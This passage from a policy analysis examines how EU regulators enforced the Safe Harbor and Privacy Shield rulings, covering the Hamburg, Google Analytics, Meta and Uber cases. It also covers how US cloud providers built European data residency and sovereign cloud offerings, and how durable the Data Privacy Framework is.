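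Trade data suggest that the frameworks had some value. *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) compares trade between pairs of countries with and without an adequacy decision, and finds that adequacy raised digital trade with the EU by 7 to 9% relative to non-digital trade. A 2025 manuscript of the study puts the effect of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield at around 8%, but that estimate is statistically weak, and the effect disappears under a broader definition of digital trade. The manuscript also suggests that digital exports dropped after Safe Harbor fell in 2015 and recovered the next year, but only as a possible explanation for an odd result in one of its checks. The data end in 2020, too early to show the effect of losing Privacy Shield.

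An effect of this size would slightly qualify the surveys' findings. Existing suppliers kept their customers, but some new business may never have started because the contracts were too much trouble. That is still far from a halt in trade. *The economic costs of restricting the cross border flow of data* (2021) projected that a complete ban on sending personal data across borders would cut the EU's imports of digital services from the United States by 31%, but no such ban followed the ruling.

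Privacy law can change what companies do with data by changing the cost of holding it. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to estimate that EU firms cut their data storage by 26% in response to the GDPR. Their estimate covers the whole regulation, not the transfer rules specifically, and a measurement of this kind is missing for the 2020 ruling.

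### Sensible redundancy or compliance on paper?

A company that had both Privacy Shield and SCCs in place for the same transfer still had a valid legal instrument on the day the court struck down the framework. Continuing the transfer also made business sense. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 75% of companies that sent data outside the EU expected higher costs if they had to stop, and 57% said they could no longer offer certain products or services. Almost all of these companies used cloud services that moved data abroad.

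But this redundancy gave companies less protection than the surveys suggested. The surveys asked about whole companies, so a firm that reported two legal bases may have used one for payroll and the other for marketing, with no fallback for either. Even where both covered the same file, SCCs only helped a company if the Commission's decision was struck down, and did nothing to prevent US surveillance. Only a change to the transfer itself, such as sending less data or keeping the encryption key in Europe, would have addressed the surveillance.

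The surveys suggest that most companies did not make such changes. Signing SCCs before the ruling was sound preparation, but the ruling made the assessment essential, and in autumn 2020 about half of the companies estimated to use SCCs had not done one. Skipping it saved them money as long as no regulator asked to see it. Many of these companies complied only on paper or not at all, especially the small firms that did not know they were using SCCs. The other half may have done careful work or just filled in a template; the surveys did not measure which.

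## How did regulators enforce the rulings?

Regulators enforced both rulings slowly and against few companies. After Safe Harbor fell in October 2015, they jointly gave companies until the end of January 2016, and the best-known fines that followed totaled €28,000. After Privacy Shield fell in July 2020, they allowed no grace period, yet the first important decisions took about a year and a half. The largest fines were €1.2 billion for Facebook's parent company Meta, almost three years after the ruling, and €290 million for Uber, about four years after it. Both companies challenged their fines.

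### The grace period of 2015

The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party (replaced by the EDPB in 2018), responded to the first ruling within ten days. In a statement of 16 October 2015, they called any transfer still made under Safe Harbor unlawful (Article 29 Working Party, 2015). Companies could keep using SCCs and binding corporate rules while the authorities studied how the ruling affected those tools. If governments found no solution with the United States by the end of January 2016, the authorities would take "all necessary and appropriate actions", which could include coordinated enforcement.

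The statement did not suspend the law, and each authority remained free to act on complaints. Legal commentary on Mondaq nevertheless described it as something like a grace period, and added that much would depend on each regulator's policy and culture. The deadline also put pressure on governments, because the authorities thought no contract could solve the problem of mass surveillance. The Commission announced a political agreement on Privacy Shield on 2 February 2016, two days after the deadline, and the authorities never carried out the coordinated enforcement.

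Hamburg's authority acted on its own, contacting 35 international companies based in the city and reviewing how they sent data to the United States. Most had switched to SCCs, but a few still had no valid legal basis six months after the ruling. On 6 June 2016 the authority announced three fines, which Fortune's *Why German Regulators Fined Adobe and Unilever Over U.S. Data Transfers* (2016) lists: €8,000 for the software company Adobe, €9,000 for Punica, a juice maker owned by PepsiCo, and €11,000 for the consumer goods company Unilever.

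Each company had faced a maximum fine of €300,000, according to delegedata's *Hamburg Data Protection Watchdog Fines International Companies For Illegal Data Transfers*. Hamburg's commissioner, Johannes Caspar, reduced the fines because all three companies had signed SCCs during the proceedings. He promised stricter measures for future infringements. He doubted whether SCCs protected the data well enough, but did not object to their use for the time being.

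Companies in Hamburg could therefore avoid a fine by signing a standard contract, and had several months to do it. The rate of switching was probably lower elsewhere, because a company that gets a letter from its regulator has an extra reason to fix its contracts.

### No grace period in 2020

The EDPB took a harder line after the second ruling. One week later, it told companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2020) that they had no grace period in which to keep transferring data without assessing their legal basis, because the court had granted none.

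The EDPB repeated the court's requirements for companies that used SCCs and applied them to binding corporate rules too. A company that intended to continue a transfer despite a negative assessment had to notify its regulator. The EDPB was still analysing the judgment and could not yet say which supplementary measures would be good enough. SCL's *EDPB FAQs clarify the impact of the decision in Schrems II* (2020) reported that some national regulators meanwhile told organisations not to take any immediate decisions. Companies that asked in July 2020 whether they had to act at once could therefore get different official answers.

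The promised guidance, Recommendations 01/2020, appeared in draft on 10 November 2020, almost four months after the ruling. The EDPB adopted the final version on 18 June 2021. It sets out six steps for exporters:

1. **Know the transfers.** The exporter maps where its personal data goes, including data that a supplier passes on to others. The EDPB (2021) admitted that this could be difficult.
2. **Verify the transfer tool.** The exporter identifies the legal route for each transfer. If a valid adequacy decision covers it, the remaining steps fall away, except that the exporter must watch whether the decision stays in force.
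3. **Assess the destination's law and practice.** The exporter checks whether anything there would stop the tool from working.
4. **Adopt supplementary measures.** These can be technical, contractual or organisational.
5. **Take any formal steps the measures require.** For example, an exporter that wants to change the standard clauses in a way that contradicts them needs its regulator's authorisation.
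6. **Re-evaluate at intervals.** The exporter repeats the assessment when the law or the circumstances change.

The third step changed between the draft and the final version. The draft told exporters to rely on objective factors and disregard how likely the authorities were to access the data. Under the final version, as summarised by DataGuidance, a legal news service, exporters could consider how the authorities behaved in practice and what experience the recipient had. That made many transfers easier to justify, so a company that had followed the draft strictly during the winter might have stopped a transfer that it could have continued under the final text. In the draft, which Mondaq also covered, the EDPB could find no effective measure for the common case of a cloud provider that needs to read the data.

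### The Google Analytics decisions

Complaints led to most of the enforcement that followed. In August 2020, a month after the ruling, noyb filed 101 complaints across the European Economic Area against website operators that used Google Analytics, which measures a site's traffic, or Facebook's login tools. When someone opened a page with Google Analytics, the page's code sent Google an identifier for the visitor's browser, the visitor's IP address and details of the visit. The EDPB set up a task force so that the national authorities would handle the complaints consistently.

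Austria's authority decided first, in December 2021, and the decision became public in January 2022. It found that an Austrian health website had breached Article 44 of the GDPR, the general rule that transfers must not undermine the protection of personal data. The operator had SCCs with Google, and Google had added supplementary measures, such as encryption and a review of each government demand. The authority found these safeguards ineffective because Google held the encryption keys and was subject to Section 702. It rejected the complaint against Google because the transfer rules in Chapter V put the duty on the exporter.

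French and Italian regulators reached similar conclusions in February and June 2022. The French authority gave a site operator one month to comply, the Italian authority gave one 90 days, and neither imposed a fine. But in mid-2023, Sweden's authority fined the telephone operator Tele2 about €1 million and the online retailer CDON about €25,000.

These decisions put the legal burden on website operators, who could remove Google Analytics but could not change how Google stored or encrypted the data. In July 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework gave transfers to certified US companies a new legal basis, so operators that had kept the tool and received no decision by then could generally continue using it.

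### Meta's €1.2 billion fine

The Irish regulator opened its inquiry into Facebook's transfers in August 2020, but court proceedings held it up until May 2021. In July 2022, the regulator sent the other European authorities a draft decision in which it found a breach of Article 46(1), which allows transfers without an adequacy decision only if the exporter provides appropriate safeguards. Meta had signed the Commission's 2021 clauses and added supplementary measures. According to the Data Protection Commission (2023), these arrangements did not address the risks that the Court of Justice had identified.

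The authorities agreed that Meta should suspend the transfers, but they disagreed about further sanctions. Four of the 47 authorities wanted a fine as well, and two of those four also wanted an order covering the data already sent. The Irish regulator objected that anything beyond a suspension would be disproportionate. It referred the dispute to the EDPB, which decided against it in April 2023. In the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023), its chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the infringement "very serious" because the transfers were "systematic, repetitive and continuous".

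The final decision of 12 May 2023 therefore imposed the fine and ordered Meta to suspend transfers within five months and to end the unlawful processing in the United States, including storage of data already sent, within six months. Meta's executives said that overruling the Irish regulator "raises serious questions". They also complained that transfers to countries such as China went largely unchallenged, The Jakarta Post (2023) reported.

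In Ireland, an appeal automatically suspends a fine but not an order to stop transfers, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, which covers a later case. Meta therefore had to ask the Irish High Court for a stay. It told the court that without one it would lose about $714 million in revenue and might have to delete user data in bulk, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook owner granted stay on order that it suspend Europe-US data transfers* (2023). The court granted the stay in June and later extended it to 31 July. Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine* gives 12 October as the deadline for suspending transfers. The DPF took effect three months earlier, on 10 July, so Meta had a new legal basis for its transfers before it had to stop them.

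Meta also challenged the EDPB's decision in the General Court, the EU's lower court. That case waited on one brought by WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The General Court had ruled that companies could not sue the EDPB because it addresses its decisions to national regulators. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed and let WhatsApp's case proceed. The ruling also allowed Meta's appeal to go ahead, according to Newman (2026) in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

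A similar Irish case gives some guidance on how courts might treat such decisions. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million for giving staff in China access to Europeans' data, and ordered it to suspend those transfers. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the finding and the fine but told the regulator to reconsider the suspension. TikTok can keep sending the data in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). However, Meta has an argument that TikTok lacked, because the regulator that fined Meta had not wanted to fine it.

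### How Uber came to have no transfer tool

Uber's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint on behalf of drivers, who numbered 172 by September. The French authority passed the complaint to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The data Uber stored on servers in the United States included drivers' locations, photos and payment details and, in some countries, their criminal and health records.

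According to Data Protection Report (2024), a law firm's blog, Uber's Dutch and American companies had SCCs between them until August 2021. When the Commission adopted new clauses in June 2021, it stated in the recitals, the explanatory text before the legal provisions, that they were not meant for recipients already subject to the GDPR. Uber's US company was already subject to it because the GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Uber concluded that it could not use the new clauses and removed the old ones on 6 August. It had no other safeguard in place until it joined the DPF in November 2023.

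In a May 2022 Q&A, the Commission repeated that the clauses "do not work" for such recipients and said it was preparing another set of clauses for them. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €290 Million* (Alvarez, Jehl and colleagues, 2025) says that Uber relied on this document. But Uber had removed its clauses nine months earlier, so the Q&A could only have confirmed a decision Uber had already made on the basis of the recitals.

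Uber made three main arguments, and the Dutch authority rejected them all:

- **The GDPR already applied in the United States.** Uber said that the transfer rules added nothing when the recipient had to follow the whole GDPR anyway. The authority replied that both sets of rules apply, because European regulators can't easily enforce the GDPR against a company abroad.
- **There was no transfer.** A driver's phone sent data straight to the US servers, and under the EDPB's own guidelines, a person who gives data directly to a foreign company does not make a transfer. The authority treated the Dutch company as the exporter, because it signed the drivers' contracts and determined how they came to supply the data.
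- **The contract exception in Article 49 applied.** The authority found that the transfers were continuous, whereas the exception covers only occasional ones. It also thought that Uber centralised its data in the United States for efficiency and did not need to do so.

The authority imposed the €290 million fine on 22 July 2024 for breaching Article 44 and announced it in August. It held that Uber "could have known" from the GDPR, the court's case law and other regulators' decisions that transfers to the United States needed safeguards. In setting the amount, it considered the sensitivity of the data, the 27 months the breach lasted and Uber's size. It fined Uber even though the company had already ended the breach by joining the DPF.

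Uber called the fine "completely unjustified" and said it had complied during three years of "immense uncertainty", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Uber to appeal Dutch DPA fine of €290m*. In Data Protection Report's view, Uber had made a good-faith attempt to comply in an area with no obvious solution. The authority never said which safeguard Uber should have used. This criticism is reasonable, because the Commission had told companies like Uber not to use its clauses and was still working on the replacement three years later.

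But the Commission had not said that these companies could go without a safeguard. Existing contracts on the old clauses could stay in force until 27 December 2022, so Uber could apparently have kept its clauses for another sixteen months. The clauses would still have required an assessment of US law, which Uber might also have failed, but it would have been in a much better position than with no transfer tool.

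Uber's appeal suspends the fine, according to Euronews (2024). Privacy International's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €290 million* puts the expected length of the proceedings at four years.

### The Commission pays €400

The Commission, which had negotiated both failed frameworks, broke the transfer rules itself. In March 2022 Thomas Bindl, a German citizen, registered for an event through a Commission website and chose to sign in with Facebook. The sign-in link sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. No adequacy decision covered the transfer, and the Commission had no SCCs or other safeguard in place.

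On 8 January 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay Bindl €400, because the transfer had left him uncertain about what would happen to his data. The court applied Article 46 of Regulation 2018/1725, which sets much the same transfer rules for EU institutions as the GDPR does for everyone else. It rejected his other claims, including one about data that passed through Amazon's network. The Belgian lawyer Wery (2025) titled his article *L'arroseur arrosé*, a French expression for someone caught by his own trick.

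The €400 award matters more than its size suggests because the court granted it for the transfer of a single internet address and required no proof of financial loss. If 100,000 visitors each won the same amount, the total would be €40 million. However, each visitor would have to show that the transfer had harmed them personally, and a national court applying the GDPR to a company could value the harm differently.

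### The cases compared

The table measures the Hamburg delay from the 2015 ruling and the others from the 2020 ruling.

| Case | Legal basis | Delay | Sanction | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, Punica and Unilever (Hamburg, 2016) | German law under the 1995 Directive | 8 months | Fines of €28,000 in total | Fines final by June 2016 |
| Google Analytics (several countries, 2022–23) | GDPR, Article 44 | 17 months to 3 years | Mostly findings and orders; Swedish fines of about €1 million and €25,000 | DPF offered a new legal basis from July 2023 |
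| Meta (Ireland, 2023) | GDPR, Article 46(1) | 34 months | €1.2 billion; orders to suspend transfers and end unlawful storage | DPF arrived before the deadlines; appeal pending in August 2026 |
| Uber (Netherlands, 2024) | GDPR, Article 44 | 4 years | €290 million | Fine suspended during an appeal expected to take four years |
| Bindl v Commission (General Court, 2025) | Regulation 2018/1725, Article 46 | 4½ years | €400 in damages | Other claims failed at first instance |

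Fines jumped partly because the GDPR raised the legal maximum. Under the 1995 Directive, each country set its own penalties, and Hamburg's regulator could not impose a fine above €300,000. The GDPR allows fines for unlawful transfers of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Was enforcement predictable?

Within a week of the 2020 ruling, companies knew that Privacy Shield no longer covered them and that standard contractual clauses (SCCs) required an assessment. But they could hardly have known which companies regulators would sanction, when, or how large the penalties would be.

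A company's chance of a penalty depended largely on whether somebody complained about it. noyb chose which websites to complain about, the French drivers' group brought the case against Uber, and the inquiry into Meta grew out of a dispute that Max Schrems had started in 2013. Hamburg's review is the exception, because the authority selected the companies itself. The German employer with one US payroll firm was unlikely to be penalized unless an employee complained, even if it had never assessed the transfer. In the surveys of autumn 2020, about half of the companies thought to use SCCs had not assessed their transfers, and presumably very few of them were penalized.

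The size of the sanction was even harder to foresee. An Austrian website operator and Meta both used SCCs with supplementary measures that regulators found inadequate. The operator received no fine, while Meta received the largest in the GDPR's history. The number of people affected and the scale of the transfers justify a large difference, but the Irish regulator had looked at the same facts in Meta's case and proposed no fine.

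Official advice gave companies limited protection. Meta used the Commission's clauses, and a Commission vice-president had said on the day of the ruling that data could continue to flow under such clauses. Uber followed the Commission's view of which clauses it could use, but drew a conclusion from it that the Commission had not stated. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that companies may no longer be able to rely on the Commission's questions and answers, even to reduce a fine. The Commission drafts the clauses, but independent regulators enforce the law and the courts make the final decision on what it means. A company that acts on advice from one of them should therefore check whether the others have agreed.

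Late penalties also made it hard for companies to know when their legal risk had ended. The Dutch authority fined Uber eight months after Uber joined the DPF, for transfers that had begun three years before the fine. According to Euronews, CCIA, a technology industry association, complained that such retroactive fines created legal uncertainty about everything companies had done online between 2020 and 2023, from video calls to payments. The transfer rules had applied throughout, so "retroactive" is a poor description, but the uncertainty was real because a new framework made future transfers lawful without excusing old ones.

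### The regulators' side

The regulators had good reasons to go slowly. They could not make unlawful transfers lawful, so at most they could delay enforcement. In 2015 they announced a deadline and a fallback that companies could use in the meantime. The court's 2020 judgment cast doubt on that fallback too. A general promise to delay enforcement would also have been hard to reconcile with the judgment, which required authorities to suspend or prohibit transfers that lacked adequate protection.

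Regulators also had far too few people to check every exporter. Ireland's authority, the lead regulator for most of the large US technology companies, had about 150 staff in 2020 for all its work. Litigation delayed its inquiry into Meta by months, and the inquiry then needed the involvement of every other authority in the European Economic Area. Fines led to more litigation, and by February 2026 the Irish regulator had collected only €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion it had imposed on large technology companies since 2020, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026). Those figures cover all kinds of privacy breaches, but they help explain why a regulator might hesitate to start another large case.

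Above all, regulators had no more power than companies to change US surveillance law. In 2015 the Article 29 Working Party called on EU governments and institutions to negotiate with Washington. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *German Data Protection Authority Fines Three Companies for U.S. Data Transfers* (2016) called a change in that law highly unlikely. Fining one exporter would not change it, and ordering all transfers to stop would have hit thousands of businesses that had no say in it.

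This defence justifies the delay better than it justifies the uneven burden on companies. Those that stopped a transfer or paid for a European alternative in 2020 bore the cost at once, while most of those that carried on as before paid nothing and could use the DPF three years later. Regulators could have reduced this unfairness without many more staff by doing what Hamburg did in 2016, which was to ask a sample of companies for their paperwork, set a deadline and impose small fines on those that had done nothing.

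## Did the rulings move data and computing to Europe?

Some data and computing moved to Europe, but US companies kept most of the control. Since 2021 the large US cloud providers have built ways for European customers to keep their data in Europe, and the 2020 ruling probably prompted the first of them. Yet Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who has challenged the DPF in court. He gave the figure at a hearing in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

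### Four questions about one server

Data residency is a provider's promise to store, and sometimes process, data in a named region. Suppose the German employer moves its payroll file to a data centre in Frankfurt that a US cloud company runs. It still has four things to check:

- Where does the provider store the file? The answer should include backups and logs.
- Where does it process the file? The disks may be in Frankfurt while an added service, such as an AI assistant, sends the text to another continent.
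- Who can reach the file remotely? Access by a support engineer in Ohio would count as a transfer.
- Which governments can compel the provider to hand it over? This depends on who owns and controls the provider as well as where its servers are.

A promise to keep data in Europe covers storage and perhaps processing. It limits remote access only if the contract includes that restriction, and no contract can rule out a government order for the data.

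### What a US order can reach

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, makes a server's location largely irrelevant in criminal investigations. Richard (2025), a French senator, explains in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* that US authorities can make a provider disclose data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored outside the United States. They need a warrant from a judge, who must find reason to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. Richard reads the statute as covering the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and even non-US companies with American customers.

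Control matters under Section 702 too. According to noyb, US law can't compel a company to provide data outside its possession, custody or control. But if a US parent company can log in to the Frankfurt server, it can probably obtain the payroll file and hand it over. The EDPB warned that the duty to hand over data may extend to the encryption keys.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a provider that receives a US order risks breaking EU law if it complies and US law if it refuses.

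In the French Senate on 10 June 2025, senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French consent. The Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* quotes his answer, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it). Carniaux added that such a disclosure had never happened. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he said that Microsoft could refuse only formally unfounded requests and needed permission from the US authorities before telling a customer about a request.

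His testimony confirmed that Microsoft has a legal duty to comply, but it doesn't show that the US government often uses this power. At the May 2026 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, Microsoft said that it had never disclosed data from European public administrations and had one case involving a private company in three years. AWS said that no request had led it to give the US government data from businesses or governments outside the United States. Google said that it complied with judges' orders wherever it operated, and that US rules let it report intelligence requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

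Latombe doubted that companies could publish exact counts if secrecy orders covered some of the requests. His doubt is reasonable, so the published figures can't show how often US intelligence agencies obtain European data from these providers.

### Why encryption rarely solves the problem for AI

Encryption works well when the provider only has to store data. In its six-step guidance for exporters, the EDPB accepted encrypted backup with a foreign host if the exporter encrypts the data before sending it and the keys stay with the exporter or with someone it trusts in Europe. The encryption must also hold for as long as the data needs to stay secret, because an agency could copy the file today and decrypt it years later with better computers. The EDPB also accepted some transfers in which names and other identifiers stay in Europe, or in which several providers in different countries each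 get a fragment that is meaningless on its own.

The answer changes when the provider must read the data. The EDPB was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for a cloud service of this kind in a country whose surveillance law goes too far and applies in practice. As with the payroll firm, encryption does not help if the provider has the keys. The EDPB reached the same conclusion about a company that gives a parent abroad access to its personnel files. These findings concern transfers, so they cover a server in Frankfurt only if someone outside Europe can access the data. But a provider that can read a file in Frankfurt can also disclose it to a government.

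Most AI services belong in this category. Suppose the employer adds an assistant that answers employees' questions about their payslips. An employee's question and payslip travel to the provider in encrypted form, and the provider's software decrypts them so the model can calculate an answer. While it does so, the salary is in the machine's memory in readable form. Researchers have developed methods for computing on encrypted data, but these require so much extra computation that they are rarely practical for large models.

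Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected area of the chip that the cloud company's staff are not supposed to be able to read. The customer can check which software is running there before releasing its key. Microsoft told the French inquiry that it can't supply data when customers use this method and keep the keys in their own vaults. AWS made a similar claim for Nitro, the security system in its servers, and argued that a company only has to hand over data it can technically access.

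If these claims are right, confidential computing could protect the payslip assistant as well. There are three reasons for caution:

- The EDPB did not include the method among the cases it accepted in 2021, although it allowed that new technology might help.
- The customer has to trust hardware and software updates that often come from the same US company. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption insufficient against foreign orders, mainly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too, as Richard reports.
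- noyb points out that a foreign government may treat a deliberate technical barrier as a breach of its own law.

### Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

Microsoft announced its EU Data Boundary on 6 May 2021, ten months after the court struck down Privacy Shield. Mackie (2021), in *Microsoft Details 'EU Data Boundary' Plan for Its Cloud Services*, reported that the company meant to finish by the end of 2022. It took until February 2025. The boundary now covers the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, which include Switzerland and Norway, and Microsoft built it in three stages:

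- From January 2023 it covered customer data. Microsoft (2025) defines this as everything customers provide through its services, such as text, images, video and software.
- In January 2024 Microsoft (2024) added pseudonymised personal data from the logs that its systems produce automatically.
- In February 2025 it added the logs and case notes that customers and Microsoft exchange for technical support.

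Microsoft's EU Data Boundary does not stop all transfers. The company's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* says that staff outside the boundary will access some data remotely. They may use virtual desktops that run on machines inside it, so that no data remains abroad afterwards. This reduces the risk of stray copies, but the remote access is still a transfer. TechRepublic's *Landmark EU Data Boundary for Microsoft Cloud is Complete* adds that some customer data may leave the boundary during rare security incidents.

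Microsoft's *Change log* records every notable change to the boundary's documentation. Many of the entries for 2023 and 2024 remove an exception because a service had moved its data inside the boundary, but several entries about AI add exceptions. In July 2024 Microsoft introduced an optional "global" way of running AI models on Azure, its cloud platform. This option may process customer data outside the boundary, and another that Microsoft added in December 2024 may store data outside it.

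In January 2026 Microsoft added Anthropic's models to the list of continuing transfers that apply to all services in the boundary. In April 2026 it made a similar change for its Copilot assistants in Microsoft 365 and several business products, which now send some data outside the boundary on an ongoing basis. These include Copilot Studio, the tool for building such assistants, although Microsoft had announced in September 2024 that Copilot Studio processed all pseudonymised personal data inside the boundary.

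An employer that bought European data residency for its office software in 2023 therefore can't assume that the same promise covers an AI feature it switches on in 2026. It has to check whether the promise covers each model and each way of running it. Many customers get their models through a cloud company, whose terms then matter as much as the model developer's. Azure, for example, offers more than 11,000 models, including some from OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

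### AWS's separate cloud and the French partnerships

AWS went further than Microsoft by building a second cloud. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS. It has its own security operations centre and a new parent company led by EU citizens, according to Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*. AWS told the French inquiry that only European staff handle daily operations and support, and that the cloud could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world.

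The AWS European Sovereign Cloud offered more than 100 services, including AI, compared with over 200 on the main AWS platform. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* puts the planned investment in Germany at more than €7.8 billion by 2040.

This arrangement deals with storage, processing and remote access. But Amazon still owns the new company, so the data's protection from US orders depends on whether a US court would find that Amazon controls it. European managers and technical separation would strengthen Amazon's argument that it does not. Richard, however, reads the CLOUD Act as still applying to a European subsidiary.

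Two French ventures try to remove US ownership as well. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology. Google has only a non-voting observer's seat at S3NS. Both ventures were designed for SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security label, which requires protection from non-European law. Google told the inquiry that it could never obtain the label itself because it is American.

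After about five years of work, S3NS received the label in December 2025 for infrastructure, platforms and containers (packages that let software run on different machines). The label did not cover ready-made software such as office suites.

According to Richard, France's national audit court found that services with the label cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. Partly because of this cost, a Senate committee in December 2025 narrowed a bill that would have required all public bodies to use such protected hosting. The committee limited the requirement to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and delayed it until 2030.

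The French ventures still depend on US technology. The Senate inquiry rejected Bleu as a lasting solution because its American supplier could cut off access.

| Option | Storage and processing | Access from outside Europe | Exposure to US orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft EU Data Boundary | In Europe, with listed exceptions, several for AI | Possible for some staff | Microsoft must comply with valid orders |
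| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | In the EU | None for daily operations, according to AWS | Depends on whether Amazon controls the data |
| Bleu and S3NS | In clouds that French companies run | US supplier has no operational control | Lower, but the technology is American |
| Customer-held keys | Wherever the provider is | Staff see only encrypted data | Provider can hand over only encrypted data, but can't process it normally |

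### How much moved?

The best available evidence on market share shows little movement away from US providers. Latombe's 70% figure measures sales in Europe, whether the servers are in Frankfurt or Virginia, so it does not show where the data is stored. It is consistent with surveys after the 2020 ruling, in which few companies planned to drop their foreign suppliers. Cloud services account for only about 20% of organisations' computing, according to AWS, which has a commercial interest in cloud adoption. Much of the rest presumably never left the customers' own buildings.

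US companies have invested heavily in Europe. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft completes EU Data Boundary for Microsoft Cloud* reports that Microsoft put more than $20 billion into AI and cloud infrastructure in Europe in the sixteen months before it finished the boundary. In May 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest more than €15 billion in France over three years, though that includes its warehouses and other businesses. We can't tell from these sums how many AI chips are running in Europe, what share of the world's AI computing it has, or how much of the new capacity serves European customers.

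France's national health data platform shows how slowly an existing service can change providers. The government created it in 2019 to support medical research and put it on Azure. According to the Sénat, documents suggested that a French host could meet the security requirements, but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years but has hosted it for at least six. In July 2025 it was still on Azure, and the Senate inquiry thought a move remained distant. By April 2026 the platform had chosen Scaleway, a French cloud company, according to software firms' testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

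### Did the rulings cause it?

The evidence that the rulings moved data to Europe is strongest for Microsoft's EU Data Boundary. In November 2020 the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) predicted that the EDPB's draft guidance might force organisations to keep more personal data in Europe, and Microsoft announced its plan six months later. The design also fits this explanation, because moving pseudonymised identifiers out of US logs reduces the number of transfers a customer has to justify under the GDPR but does little for industrial policy or defence against hackers.

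However, some of the shift began earlier. AWS opened its first data centres in France in 2017, and a French law of 2016 already directed public bodies to protect the independence of their information systems. The work also continued after the DPF took effect in July 2023, and Microsoft finished two of its three stages after that date. The timing is consistent with Microsoft preparing for the loss of the new framework, but also with its customers wanting European hosting for other reasons.

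Distrust of Washington explains more of what happened in 2025 and 2026 than the rulings do. Neither ruling required anyone to build a cloud that could keep running after a break with the United States, an ability AWS now advertises. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that a French parliamentary inquiry devoted a chapter to the threat of a digital cut-off and heard from Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, whose judges the United States has sanctioned. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026) records that a French government circular of February 2026 defines digital sovereignty as control over dependence on non-European suppliers. Heise online linked the political upheaval since Donald Trump returned to office to companies' interest in alternatives, and reported a marked rise in demand for providers such as Nextcloud, a German maker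 of collaboration software.

Industrial policy has encouraged data centres in Europe, but the promise of American investment in them also seems to have weakened a proposal to keep European data beyond the reach of American law. France had tried to require immunity from foreign law in an EU security certificate for cloud services. Richard reports that Germany backed away from this after AWS announced its German investment, and that the requirement disappeared from the drafts in April 2024. When AWS later opened its sovereign cloud, Brandenburg's economy minister expected companies to invest up to €30 billion in data centres in the state, according to Land Brandenburg's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud geht in Betrieb* (2026).

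The security evidence on where to store data is mixed. ANSSI has documented growing attacks on cloud services, which supports stricter standards for hosts. But in 2022 AWS helped Ukraine's government copy more than ten petabytes of data abroad for safety, because Russian forces might destroy local data centres.

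## Is the third framework built to last?

The Data Privacy Framework (DPF) protects Europeans better on paper than Privacy Shield did, but it has the same basic weakness. It depends on promises from the US executive branch that a president can withdraw without Congress. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and an appeal is now before the Court of Justice. Several of the American institutions that the European Commission relied on in July 2023 have since weakened. Most European companies kept their US suppliers after the earlier rulings, so many would again have to find another legal basis if the framework fell.

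### What the framework added

For companies, the DPF works much as Privacy Shield did: they self-certify, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles enforcement. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) explains that the DPF differs in what the US government promised.

President Biden made those promises in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022, which responds to the Court of Justice's two main objections to Privacy Shield. The court had found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, so the order uses the EU's own terms and lets agencies intercept communications only when necessary for an approved intelligence priority and in a way proportionate to it. The order lists the aims agencies may pursue, such as countering terrorism, and forbids others, such as suppressing dissent. Agencies may collect data in bulk only for a shorter list of aims, and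 only when targeted collection would not work. The president can add to either list of permitted aims and can keep an addition secret for national security reasons.

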